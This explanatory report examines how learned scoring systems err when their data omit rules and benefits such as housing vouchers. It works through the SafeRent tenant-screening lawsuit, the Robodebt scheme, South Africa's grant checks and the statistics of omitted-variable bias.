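# How learned decision systems fail when their data omit rules, benefits and entitlements

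## What institutional facts are and how a model comes to lack them

Lenders, landlords, insurers and public agencies often judge people with the help of a learned decision system, a computer program that uses records of past cases to work out how to score new ones. The records usually include incomes, debts, dates and payments, but they often omit a right, protection or sum of money that a law, contract or public programme gives some people and that changes how things turn out for them. The program then gives those people the same scores as others with similar records, and the scores can be wrong for the whole group. The clearest documented case is SafeRent's tenant-screening score, which did not account for government vouchers that pay most of a tenant's rent. Statisticians call a general form of this problem omitted-variable bias, the error in an estimated relationship between two variables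 that comes from leaving out a third variable related to both.

### Facts that exist because of a rule

Holding a voucher is an institutional fact, whereas being tall is not. The American philosopher John Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, uses the term for facts that depend on rules of a common form: X counts as Y in context C. Kicking a ball into a net (X) counts as a goal (Y) in a football match (C), but not when nobody is playing. The status Y carries what Searle calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, contrasts institutional facts with brute facts. It is a brute fact that a twenty-dollar bill is a piece of paper, but an institutional fact that the paper is a twenty-dollar bill. It can buy lunch because people accept it as money, which its physical properties don't explain.

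Smit and Buekens (2023) illustrate the formula with a line that counts as the goal line in the context of a football game. Public benefits also depend on context, since an income that counts as grounds for help with the rent in one city may not in another.

One status can also be the basis for another. In Searle's example, certain noises count as a sentence, certain sentences count as a promise, some promises count as a legal contract, and one kind of contract counts as getting married. A rent subsidy works the same way. A signed form counts as an application, approval makes the applicant a recipient, and the state owes a recipient part of the rent. A table that lacks a single column can therefore omit a whole series of rights and duties.

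In this report, a rule is a law, regulation, contract term or official policy that gives people a status or attaches consequences to one. This definition is broader than Searle's category of "counts as" rules. He separates those from rules that merely regulate an existing activity, as the rule to keep right regulates driving. Searle's 2015 paper is largely an attack on Hindriks and Guala, who think that "counts as" rules can be reduced to instructions about what to do. Searle replies that no set of instructions amounts to a right. Their dispute matters little for predicting outcomes. A ban on cutting off a household's heating in winter only regulates, in Searle's terms, yet it can change what happens to the household as surely as a grant does.

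A benefit is something a rule provides, such as money, a service or a protection. An entitlement is the right to a benefit, whether or not the person has claimed it. A pensioner can be entitled to a discount but not receive it because they never sent in the form, so a list of payments is a poor guide to who is entitled.

Searle argues that most money has no physical existence beyond a bank's record of it, so changing the record changes the money. In Smith and Searle's exchange *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), the philosopher Barry Smith objects that a blip on a disk represents money but does not itself count as money, and that Searle confuses the record of a thing with the thing. Anyone who builds a model needs this distinction, because a family holds its voucher whether or not a screening company's database has a column for it.

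On Searle's account, institutional facts exist only insofar as people represent them, so somebody, such as a housing authority, insurer or benefits office, usually keeps a list of them. Unclaimed entitlements are an exception, because there may be no office that has the names of the people entitled. The facts a model lacks are therefore often on file elsewhere, in a register that nobody joined to the training table.

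### From records to a decision

Suppose an electricity company asks some new customers for a deposit. It has records on 10,000 past customers, from which it builds a table with one row for each. Some columns hold the features, which are the facts it wants to predict from, such as income, time at the address and earlier missed payments. Another column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome it wants to predict, in this case whether the customer fell sixty days behind on payments within a year.

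Training means finding a formula that predicts the label from the features with as little error as possible. Commonly, a program starts with arbitrary weights on the features, computes a prediction for every row, and measures how far the predictions are from the labels. It then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process many times. A simple model may have a dozen weights and a large one millions, but the procedure is much the same. The developer usually holds back some of the records to test the finished formula.

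For a new customer, the formula turns the features into a score, which here estimates the probability that the customer will fall behind. The company then picks a cutoff. If the cutoff is 50 percent, everyone with a higher score has to pay a deposit. The formula's weights come from the data, but the cutoff depends on which mistakes the company would rather make.

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 60 in 100 customers with a score of 60 percent should fall behind. Scores that are calibrated across all customers (overall calibration) may still not be calibrated among pensioners, for example (calibration within a group).

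Labels often depend on rules as well as on what happened. Searle's *What is an Institution?* (2005) observes that economics, unlike physics or chemistry, deals largely with institutional facts. People who choose labels also deal largely with such facts. Whether a customer is "sixty days behind" depends on who owes the bill, when it falls due and which payments count towards it. Parliament can change all three without any customer behaving differently.

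### Where the fact drops out

Suppose a public scheme pays most of the electricity bill for some poor households. The fact that a household belongs to the scheme can go missing in four places.

The simplest way a model comes to lack an institutional fact is that its data have no feature for it. If a company never asks customers whether a state scheme pays their bills, two customers with the same income and the same earlier arrears get the same score, even though the scheme covers only one of them. The omission does less harm if everyone below a certain income gets the money automatically, because training can then pick up the effect from the income column. It does more harm when people with identical features differ in whether they get it, for instance because they have to apply or because the fund runs out.

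A rule may also have shaped the outcomes recorded in the training data. If a temporary law barred the company from listing customers as in arrears, the labels from those years show customers with unpaid bills as reliable payers.

Sometimes the column exists, but staff filled it in for only some people. Customers who claimed the subsidy through the company have a tick, but those who claimed it at the town hall have a blank, which the developer reads as "no subsidy".

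A company that records everything properly may still sell its model to a firm in a country without the subsidy scheme. A customer there who has the same features as a subsidised customer in the company's own country pays the whole bill.

A system can have several of these faults at once, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, adding a subsidy column does not correct the distorted arrears.

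### When the rule is there but wrongly coded

In two well-known failures of automated welfare administration, people wrote the decision steps by hand, so these cases resemble the failures of learned systems but are not quite the same.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from early 2015 to late 2019, according to Services Australia. It took a benefit recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared each share with what the person had reported for that fortnight. The scheme demanded repayment from recipients who could not explain the difference. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, recounts that a royal commission later found the averaging was often inaccurate and did not follow the method of calculating income in social security law. The government eventually cancelled the debts based on averaging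 and repaid what it had collected.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults of working age without sufficient means. Applicants are vetted by automated checks of government databases and bank accounts. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, a High Court challenge to the system, Twala (2025) found that the databases were out of date. The judge also found that the bank check treated every deposit as income and refused anyone who received more than R624 in a month, although "income" in the regulations meant regular money from work or investments. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

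The bank check in the South African case compared a sum with a threshold, and no part of that step was learned from past cases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley nevertheless draws lessons about AI from the case in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). His warning that such systems need watching is reasonable.

Missing facts played a part in both cases. Robodebt's operators had annual earnings when the law required fortnightly ones. The South African bank check had the amount of a deposit without its purpose, so loans and money received on someone else's behalf were counted as income. An expert witness to the Australian commission explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging harms people outside standard full-time work, especially students, because it assumes steady earnings all year, which they are unlikely to have. If a student earns A$13,000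 in thirteen fortnights of full-time work and nothing in thirteen fortnights on benefits, averaging assigns them A$500 in every fortnight, which makes their thirteen truthful reports of zero earnings look like concealed income.

A lawyer could find the fault in these systems by comparing the program's steps with the statute, without any data on outcomes, because the legal test (benefit depends on income) was written into the program. Government advisers in Australia did roughly that. According to the royal commission's findings, as quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Department of Social Services had advised that the proposed averaging was unlawful before Cabinet ministers approved the scheme in March 2015. A learned system has no written steps to compare with the statute in this way. Its weight on income is whatever fitted the past data best, and a reader can go through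 every weight without learning that a subsidy exists.

### How high accuracy hides a large error

The electricity company shows how such an omission can go undetected in testing. Suppose 9,000 of its 10,000 customers get a score of 4 percent, and 360 of them fall behind. The other 1,000 get a score of 60 percent, and 600 of them fall behind. The scores are perfectly calibrated overall. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the company is right about the 8,640 low scorers who paid and the 600 high scorers who did not, or 92.4 percent of all customers.

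Now let 100 of the high scorers have the subsidy. Only 6 of them fall behind, against 594 of the other 900. If all 1,000 have the same recorded features, the formula can give them only one number, *q*. A common measure of error in training is the squared gap between prediction and label, with 1 for falling behind and 0 for paying. Over these 1,000 customers it comes to

$$600(1-q)^2 + 400q^2,$$

which is smallest at *q* = 0.6. So training arrives at 60 percent because 60 percent is the best single answer. It is a little low for the 900 without the subsidy, whose true rate is 66 percent, and ten times too high for the 100 who have it, whose true rate is 6 percent. The company demands a deposit from all 100 and is wrong about 94 of them. Ten million records of the same kind would not help; they would only pin down the 60 percent more precisely.

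If the company learned who had the subsidy and stopped asking those customers for deposits, it would be right about 94 of the 100 where it had been right about 6. Its overall accuracy would rise from 92.4 to 93.3 percent. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a group makes up a share *p* of the customers, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = (1-p)\times\text{accuracy for the rest} + p\times\text{accuracy for the group},$$

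and even total failure on the group cannot lower the overall figure by more than *p*. Here *p* is one percent. A developer who watches only the overall figure could easily take a difference of that size for a matter of tuning.

The held-back test records are no safeguard, because they lack the same column. The developer can use them to measure accuracy by income band, by time at the address, or for any other group the table identifies, but measuring it for subsidy holders requires first finding out who they are.

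## Tenant screening that ignored housing vouchers

In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands, a complex in Malden, Massachusetts. She had a housing voucher, through which a public agency paid about 69 percent of her rent. The complex's manager, Metropolitan Management Group, turned her down in May because her SafeRent Score was too low. SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, sells these scores to landlords. Louis conceded that her credit history was poor, but offered references to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least sixteen years. Metropolitan replied that it accepted no appeals and could not override the result. She moved to a plainer apartment that cost $200 a month more.

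That summer another landlord, Corcoran Management Company, rejected Monica Douglas, whose voucher covered about 57 percent of her rent. Corcoran cited her credit history and a landlord-tenant court record. Douglas explained that a former landlord had evicted her to make room for a relative. Corcoran refused her first appeal, then accepted her after a housing advocacy group took up the case.

In May 2022 the two women and the Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that helps voucher holders find homes, sued SafeRent. Louis also sued Metropolitan. The case, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, was settled before the two sides had finished exchanging evidence, so much of what the public knows about the score comes from the plaintiffs' allegations. The federal judge Angel Kelley (2023) summarised those allegations in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* but did not test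 them.

### How a voucher pays the rent

Congress created the Section 8 housing programme, to which these vouchers belong, in 1974. The federal government provides the money, and state or local housing agencies run the scheme. A family on a low income gets a voucher from the agency and looks for a private landlord. The agency has a "payment standard", a figure that reflects what it costs to rent locally. If the rent is below that standard, the family generally pays 30 percent of its adjusted income (income after deductions for such things as children and medical costs), and the agency pays the landlord the rest directly:

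$$\text{agency's payment} = \text{rent} - 0.3\times\text{family's adjusted monthly income}.$$

If a family's adjusted income falls by $500 a month, its share of the rent falls by $150 and the agency pays the landlord $150 more. A family that picks a more expensive apartment pays a higher percentage of its income, up to 40 percent. Families in hardship can also ask the agency to waive the minimum rent.

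According to the plaintiffs' figures, agencies in Massachusetts paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month per voucher in 2021, while tenants spent $423 on rent and utilities. The agencies' share of the total was therefore just over 73 percent, which matches the figure in *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case summary by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Their share of the rent alone must be higher, because the $423 includes utilities.

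A voucher therefore changes a landlord's risk in two ways that a credit report doesn't show. The tenant has less rent to pay, and the tenant's share falls when their income falls.

### From credit file to rejection

To score an applicant for a landlord, SafeRent's program uses credit-bureau data and records of bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payments and evictions. Many of the debts in those files are unrelated to rent. Staff at the Somerville agency often met clients who had excellent rental histories but also had store credit cards in collection. The program combines the inputs into a number from 200 to 800, and a higher number is supposed to mean a better tenant. SafeRent told landlords in its marketing that they could generally expect an applicant with a score of 395 to do better than one with 385.

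The landlord sets score cutoffs beforehand. In the plaintiffs' example, a landlord might accept anyone who scores 500 or more, ask for conditions such as a larger deposit from those between 450 and 499, and reject the rest. The program compares the applicant's score with these cutoffs and reports "accept", "decline" or a conditional answer. Landlords can change the cutoffs, for instance when they have many empty apartments, but they do not know the weights on the inputs and cannot change them.

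Landlords can, however, disregard the recommendation. SafeRent Solutions (2022) emphasized this when it asked the court to dismiss the case, and Corcoran's eventual acceptance of Douglas supports it. Metropolitan's refusal to reconsider Louis seems to reflect its own policy rather than a limit in the software.

SafeRent's score counts as learned in the sense used here, though it may be a very simple model that adds and subtracts points. In its marketing, SafeRent described the score as "rules-based", which could suggest a program like Robodebt, whose steps people wrote by hand. But SafeRent also said there that it selected and weighted the factors by their statistical significance in predicting "lease performance", and weights chosen that way come from past cases.

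Little else is public. The filings do not identify the past tenancies from which SafeRent derived the weights, or the outcome they were meant to predict. SafeRent advertised that high scorers pay on time, look after the property and stay longer, and "lease performance" could mean any of these or some mixture. The inputs include credit scores, which are themselves predictions, usually of whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan.

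The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent's formula gave no credit for a voucher. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion* (2024), which asked the court to approve the settlement, supports this allegation by stating that SafeRent keeps no data on whether applicants hold vouchers. This gap is like the missing column in the electricity company's table.

According to the memorandum, SafeRent sold landlords in Massachusetts three versions of the score, called the "Affordable Model", the "Market Model" and the "No-Credit Model". Many landlords used the Affordable Model for applicants with vouchers. A landlord's choice of model could therefore have carried some information about the voucher, even without a column for it, so the omission may have been less complete than the plaintiffs alleged. The public record doesn't show whether or how the Affordable Model's weights differed,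 because SafeRent showed its documents on the three models only to the plaintiffs' lawyers, in confidence.

### How much of the risk a voucher removes

SafeRent argued that a voucher pays only part of the rent, and that a landlord can reasonably worry that a tenant with a history of unpaid debts will not pay the rest. An appeals court in New Jersey had accepted that reasoning in 2005. SafeRent also cited a handbook from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the federal department responsible for the vouchers, which allows landlords in subsidised housing to reject applicants for poor credit. The hardship exemption protects a landlord only if the tenant asks for it and the agency agrees.

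Metropolitan Management Group (2022) argued that credit history helps to show whether people will honour their obligations, however much money or subsidy they have. A landlord also has to consider whether a tenant will keep to the other terms of the lease, such as not damaging the property, because the voucher's monthly payment does not cover repairs.

These are fair reasons to give a voucher less than full weight, but the plaintiffs complained that it got none. On the Massachusetts averages, a voucher holder who stops paying altogether costs the landlord at most about 27 percent of the monthly total, provided the agency keeps paying, while a tenant without a voucher who stops paying costs the landlord all of it. If the score is meant to predict how much money a landlord will lose, two such tenants with identical credit files should get different scores.

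If it is meant to predict only whether a tenant will ever pay late, the gap could be a good deal smaller, since a person can be late with $423 as well as with $1,582. It would probably not vanish. Some people pay late because they have run out of money, and a share that falls with income makes that less likely. The size of SafeRent's error thus depends on a label that the company has not disclosed. (The next section works through the arithmetic with invented figures.)

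SafeRent also challenged the plaintiffs' inference that voucher holders have poor credit. The plaintiffs had based it on the fact that people with low incomes tend to have poor credit. SafeRent argued that housing agencies may turn down voucher applicants with bad credit, so voucher holders could have better credit than other people who are equally poor. The plaintiffs had no figures on voucher holders' credit to answer this.

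### How fair-housing law reached the score

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bars housing discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, sex and national origin. It does not list voucher status, but Massachusetts law protects people who receive housing assistance. The plaintiffs therefore argued under federal and state law that the score harmed Black and Hispanic voucher holders, and under state law alone that it harmed voucher holders of every race.

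The plaintiffs accused SafeRent of causing a disparate impact, not of intending to discriminate. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and has no adequate justification. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, in a case about housing tax credits in Texas, that people can bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act.

Disparate-impact doctrine suits cases of omission because it doesn't require proof of intent, and a developer who leaves a column out of the data rarely means to discriminate. But plaintiffs have a heavy burden, because they must tie a disparity to a particular practice of the defendant.

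On 9 January 2023 the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement of interest, a non-binding brief from the government in a lawsuit to which it is not a party. They argued that the text of the Fair Housing Act and earlier decisions support applying the Act to companies that screen tenants (U.S. Department of Justice, *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al*, 2023).

SafeRent and Metropolitan asked for dismissal, but on 26 July 2023 Kelley allowed all the housing-discrimination claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge has to take the alleged facts as true and decide only whether they would make a plausible case.

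SafeRent had argued that the Act could not apply to it because landlords make the decisions. Kelley answered that the Act forbids making housing unavailable on prohibited grounds and does not limit liability to landlords. If landlords rely on a score and cannot see or change how it is calculated, as the plaintiffs alleged, SafeRent effectively controls who gets the apartment.

The plaintiffs had cited median credit scores, as of October 2021, of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. On disparate impact, Kelley reasoned that if poor credit lowers the SafeRent Score and a low score leads to rejection, then groups with worse credit will be rejected more often. Kelley added that the risk is greater if a policy ignores how a voucher improves a tenant's ability to pay.

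Both defendants objected that the plaintiffs had offered no figures on actual rejections, and that credit history was only one factor in the score. Kelley thought the plaintiffs' inference was good enough for a complaint. SafeRent kept its weights secret, so the plaintiffs could not have supplied them, and the court could consider later which factor caused the harm. However, Kelley dismissed the claims under the state's consumer-protection law because nothing in the complaint suggested conduct bad enough to violate it.

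None of this established that the score was inaccurate or that SafeRent had broken the law. In Connecticut, a federal judge had also allowed Fair Housing Act claims to proceed against the same company, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. But after a trial, the court decided on 20 July 2023, six days before Kelley's order, that the plaintiffs had not proved that CoreLogic made housing unavailable. Although that court had accepted SafeRent's argument about who decides, Kelley did not follow its decision because it concerned a different screening service and came after a trial.

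Federal backing for such claims has since weakened. In an executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order cannot overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision or change Massachusetts law, so private plaintiffs can still sue, but they can no longer expect the kind of brief that the government filed for Louis.

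### What SafeRent agreed to

The two sides met with a mediator in November 2023 and agreed on the outline of a settlement by Christmas. The court gave final approval on 20 November 2024. SafeRent must pay up to $2.275 million, with $1.175 million going to a fund for the people affected and up to $1.1 million to the lawyers. The company denied any wrongdoing, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from treating the settlement as an admission of it.

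The money was for voucher holders who had failed to get housing in Massachusetts because of their scores. SafeRent estimated that there were between 3,300 and 4,200 of them. If all of them had claimed, each would have received about $240 to $320 on average after costs, little more than Louis's extra rent for one month.

The changes to SafeRent's practices matter more here, and published accounts of them differ. The terms are in section 3.5 of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), and they last five years:

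- When a landlord uses the Affordable Model, SafeRent may not supply a tenant-screening score or a recommendation based on one. It supplies the underlying records instead.
- When a landlord uses the Market or No-Credit Model, the landlord must certify that the applicant does not currently receive a publicly funded voucher. Without that certificate, SafeRent again supplies records and no score.
- SafeRent may score voucher holders again if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation, or another body that both sides accept finds the score valid when used for them. Scores from other companies also need outside validation.

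Fortune (2024) reported that SafeRent could not include its score "in certain cases", such as when an applicant uses a voucher, and that a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any other screening score it develops and plans to use. The agreement requires validation only where the ban on scoring applies. According to a press release from Cohen Milstein, validation is required after the five years, but the agreement requires it during them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, a summary in a database of lawsuits, described the test as one of fairness, but the agreement uses the word "valid" and does not define it. A validator could take "valid" to mean that the score predicts well among voucher holders, and a score might pass that test and still reject more Black applicants than white ones.

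Accounts also differ on where the settlement's protections apply. Cohen Milstein's case summary describes them as covering voucher holders in Massachusetts. Only people refused housing in that state could claim money, but the clauses on scoring, as worded, apply across the country. They refer to SafeRent's customers and to any federal or state voucher, without limiting either to Massachusetts.

The agreement still lets SafeRent pass on an ordinary credit score, such as a FICO score, if it names the company that produced it. A landlord can therefore reject a voucher holder using a score that also ignores vouchers and was designed to predict loan repayment. SafeRent can also rely on landlords to report who holds a voucher, without checking for itself.

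The parties filed the agreement in March 2024, and the changes had to begin within twelve months of signing, so they should be in force now and run until 2029 or 2030. SafeRent stopped scoring voucher holders, though it might instead have added the voucher to its formula. A later section compares the two remedies.

### What nobody measured

No published evidence shows how accurate the SafeRent Score was for voucher holders. A test would need data on which applicants had vouchers, what scores they received and how their tenancies went. But SafeRent did not record the vouchers, and when a landlord rejects an applicant, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved as a tenant there.

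Douglas is a rare exception because Corcoran first rejected her and then let her move in. The plaintiffs reported in August 2022 that she had paid her rent on time ever since. One tenant's payment record proves very little about a score, because even a well-calibrated score will lead landlords to reject some people who would have paid.

It is also not known whether voucher holders failed the screening more often than other applicants. SafeRent's records showed more than 18,000 Massachusetts applications between May 2020 and September 2023 with scores below the landlord's threshold for acceptance. The company's figure of 3,300 to 4,200 affected people was its estimate of how many of those applicants might have had vouchers. The parties did not say how many voucher holders passed, so a rejection rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

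The two women's cases are just as hard to check, because the plaintiffs did not state either woman's score or the cutoff she had missed. An outsider cannot tell whether counting the voucher would have raised Louis's score above Metropolitan's cutoff. Douglas had debts and an eviction on her record, and SafeRent suggested that the eviction alone could explain her rejection.

The case documents that SafeRent had no record of housing vouchers, even though a voucher changes who pays most of the rent. This is a strong reason to think the scores were too low for at least some voucher holders, but the case provides no estimate of how many were affected or by how much.

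It was not hard to find out whether someone had held a voucher. To get money from the settlement, people had to send proof of their voucher or swear that they had held one. Those without documents also had to let the fund's administrator check with the housing agency, HUD or the state's housing department. The administrator could match claimants to the agencies' records, which SafeRent had never done for its scores. With rent-payment histories added, the same match could have been used to test the score's calibration among voucher holders whom landlords accepted. The settlement calls for outside validation only if SafeRent wants to supply scores for voucher holders again.

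## The arithmetic of a missing variable

Nobody has measured how far off SafeRent's scores were for voucher holders, but the arithmetic of a missing variable shows what kind of error to expect. Leaving out a variable can distort the weights a model puts on the remaining features. It can also make the model's predictions wrong for particular people. Either problem can occur without the other.

### The omitted-variable formula

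Suppose a landlord has records of past tenants. Let *Y* be the outcome, which is 1 if the tenant missed rent within a year and 0 if not. Let *X* be the tenant's credit score in hundreds of points, and let *Z* be 1 for tenants with a voucher and 0 for the rest. A linear regression finds the straight-line formula with the smallest total squared error. With all three columns, the landlord could fit what statisticians call the long regression:

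$$Y = \alpha + \beta X + \gamma Z + e.$$

Here α is a constant and *e* is whatever the formula does not explain. The coefficient β is the change in predicted risk for each extra 100 points of credit score, among people with the same voucher status. The coefficient γ is the difference in predicted risk between people with and without vouchers who have the same credit score.

Without the voucher column, the landlord can fit only the short regression, *Y* = *a* + *bX* + *u*, in which *a* is the constant, *b* the coefficient on credit and *u* the unexplained remainder. The slope of a regression with one feature is the covariance of the feature and the outcome (how far they move together) divided by the variance of the feature (how much it varies). Putting the long regression in place of *Y* gives

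$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,\ \alpha+\beta X+\gamma Z+e)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\beta+\gamma\delta.$$

The constant drops out because it doesn't vary, and *e* drops out because least squares leaves it uncorrelated with *X*. The new symbol δ is the slope from a regression of *Z* on *X*, which here is the change in the share of people with vouchers for each extra 100 points of credit.

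The omitted-variable bias is therefore γδ. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, suggest remembering it as the missing variable's "impact times its imbalance". They also point out that the formula holds whether or not the long regression describes causes, so γ may partly reflect other differences between voucher holders and everyone else. Econometricians call this the omitted-variable bias formula and statisticians call it Cochran's formula, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022). If the landlord has data on other features too, the calculation is the same after removing the parts of *X*, *Y* and *Z* that those features explain.

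Suppose each extra 100 points of credit score lowers the risk of missed rent by 8 percentage points, and a voucher lowers it by 14. Suppose also that the share of voucher holders falls by 4 percentage points with each extra 100 points of credit score, so δ is −0.04. The short regression then gives credit a coefficient of −8 + (−14)(−0.04) = −7.44. Credit looks slightly less important than it is because people with lower scores are more likely to have a voucher, which helps them pay.

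SafeRent disputed that voucher holders have worse credit than equally poor people without vouchers. If voucher holders had better credit, δ would be positive and the short regression would exaggerate the importance of credit. If credit and vouchers were unrelated, δ would be zero and the coefficient on credit would be right.

But a correct coefficient would not help the voucher holders. The short regression makes the same predictions as the long one would if each person's *Z* were replaced with the best straight-line guess of *Z* from *X*. Writing that guess as *Ẑ*,

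$$\text{long prediction}-\text{short prediction}=\gamma\,(Z-\hat Z).$$

If credit doesn't help predict who has a voucher, and 10 percent of people have one, *Ẑ* is 0.1 for everybody. A voucher holder's predicted risk is then too high by 14 × 0.9 = 12.6 points, even though the coefficient is unbiased. If credit instead predicted voucher status perfectly, the coefficient could be badly biased and every prediction would still be right.

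### Right on average and wrong for both groups

None of this requires a linear model. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average outcome of people with the same features, as with the electricity company's 60 percent. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, use the same average in their model of algorithmic prediction. A more flexible model gets closer to that average but cannot improve on it without more information.

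Among people with the same features, let *p* be the share who hold vouchers, *r*₁ the risk of missed rent for those who do and *r*₀ the risk for those who don't. The best prediction is

$$m = p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0.$$

The estimate is too high for voucher holders by (1 − *p*)(*r*₀ − *r*₁) and too low for the others by *p*(*r*₀ − *r*₁). Weighted by group size, these errors cancel exactly.

In an invented example, a landlord has 1,000 applicants who have low credit scores and look identical in the records. Of these, 100 hold vouchers. If 6 percent of the voucher holders and 20 percent of the other 900 would miss rent, that makes 6 + 180 = 186 applicants, so a well-trained model predicts an 18.6 percent chance of missed rent for everyone.

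The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it overstates the risk of voucher holders by 12.6 points, roughly tripling it, and understates the risk of the others by 1.4 points. A landlord who refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent would refuse all 1,000 applicants. If the data had included a voucher column, the landlord could have accepted the 100 holders and expected six of them to miss rent.

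The share of voucher holders determines who bears the error. In the table, the two risks stay at 6 and 20 percent and only the share changes.

| Share with vouchers | Prediction for everyone | Too high for holders by | Too low for others by | Decision at a 10% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 13.9 points | 0.1 points | refuse all |
| 10% | 18.6% | 12.6 points | 1.4 points | refuse all |
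| 50% | 13.0% | 7.0 points | 7.0 points | refuse all |
| 80% | 8.8% | 2.8 points | 11.2 points | accept all |

The smaller a group is, the less it moves the average and the further the average is from its members' real risk. For a group that makes up 1 percent of applicants, the estimate is off by nearly the whole 14-point difference, while the error for everyone else is too small to notice. Once voucher holders make up more than about 71 percent of applicants, the landlord makes the opposite mistake and accepts people without vouchers whose real risk is twice the cutoff.

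*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), a paper on medical risk models, measures this kind of error as the average gap between outcomes and predictions within a subgroup. According to the paper, a model can seem to overestimate risk for a subgroup whose members routinely get an effective treatment, even though it is right about what would happen without the treatment. A doctor deciding whom to treat may well want to know the untreated risk, but a landlord deciding whom to accept needs to know the risk with the voucher in place. The 12.6 points are therefore an error for the landlord's purpose.

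A model is also right on average only if the people in its training records resemble the people it will judge. In Rambachan and Roth's example, police officers search people partly because of behaviour that nobody records, so a model trained on search results predicts too much contraband for the general population. A model trained on landlords' records could err in the opposite direction. Suppose landlords had accepted low-credit applicants mainly when they had a voucher, so that half of the low-credit tenants on file were voucher holders. The model would then predict 13 percent for a pool of applicants whose true average was 18.6 percent.

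### When another feature can stand in

A model can do without a voucher column if its other features reveal who has a voucher. In research on discrimination, this is usually a problem. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) explains that when developers leave race out of a model hoping to make it fair, correlated features still carry the effect of race into the predictions. When the missing variable is a benefit, correlated features can partly make up for its absence.

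A stand-in for the missing variable helps more when it separates the groups better. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, suppose the records also show whether each applicant's last address was in a building where many tenants had vouchers. This is true of 90 of the 100 voucher holders and 45 of the 900 others, and the address itself has no effect on missed rent.

The model now predicts a risk of 10.7 percent for the 135 people from the listed buildings and 19.8 percent for the other 865. The average overstatement for voucher holders falls from 12.6 points to about 5.6, but at a 10 percent cutoff the landlord still refuses every one of them. For the ten holders from other buildings, the predicted risk has risen from 18.6 to 19.8 percent. The model also greatly understates the risk for the 45 people without vouchers from the listed buildings.

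The stand-in works perfectly only if people with the same features always have the same voucher status. An automatic benefit based on income, as in the electricity example, comes close to meeting this condition. If an agency hands out vouchers by lottery among equally poor families, nothing recorded before the draw can stand in for the result. A stand-in can also stop working where the benefit goes to different people, which the later section on moving models covers.

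Experiments in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) fit this account. They compared models that had a person's group as a feature with models that did not. Models with the group label were calibrated in every setting, but models without it were miscalibrated within groups when the outcome still depended on the group after accounting for the other features. In those cases, adding the label generally improved the predictions, except where the other features already separated the groups.

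A developer cannot tell from the training process alone whether a stand-in adequately replaces the missing variable. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that fitting the recorded variables well does not establish that they contain the necessary information, and that deciding what is necessary takes knowledge of the field. It adds that including more variables is not a general solution. In the voucher example, adding ten columns on old store-card debts would do little to fix the problem.

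### Simpler models and disadvantaged groups

Developers sometimes leave out variables on purpose, to make a model cheaper or easier to explain. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that under certain conditions this harms both accuracy and equity.

In their model, applicants compete for a limited number of places. Each belongs to an advantaged group *A* or a disadvantaged group *D*, and has a list of features *x*. An applicant's true quality *f*(*x*) depends on the features and not on the group. The disadvantage lies in how common the features are. Among people with features *x*, let *n*(*x*) be the number of group *A* members for each member of group *D*. For any two sets of features *x* and *x*′, the model requires that

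$$n(x)>n(x')\quad\text{whenever } f(x)>f(x').$$

So group *A* makes up a larger share of the people with better features. The proof also assumes that every combination of features occurs in both groups and that no two averages are equal by chance.

A simple model, in the paper's sense, sorts people into cells by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the rest. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average quality as a score, just as all 1,000 low-credit applicants got 18.6 percent. Short decision trees work this way, and so does dropping a column and averaging over it.

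Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that for every such model there is a more complex one that does at least as well at every admission rate, both in the average quality of the people admitted and in the number admitted from the disadvantaged group. At some admission rates it does strictly better on both. The idea of the proof is to find a cell that groups together people of different quality, then move some of its strong disadvantaged applicants up the ranking or some of its weak advantaged applicants down.

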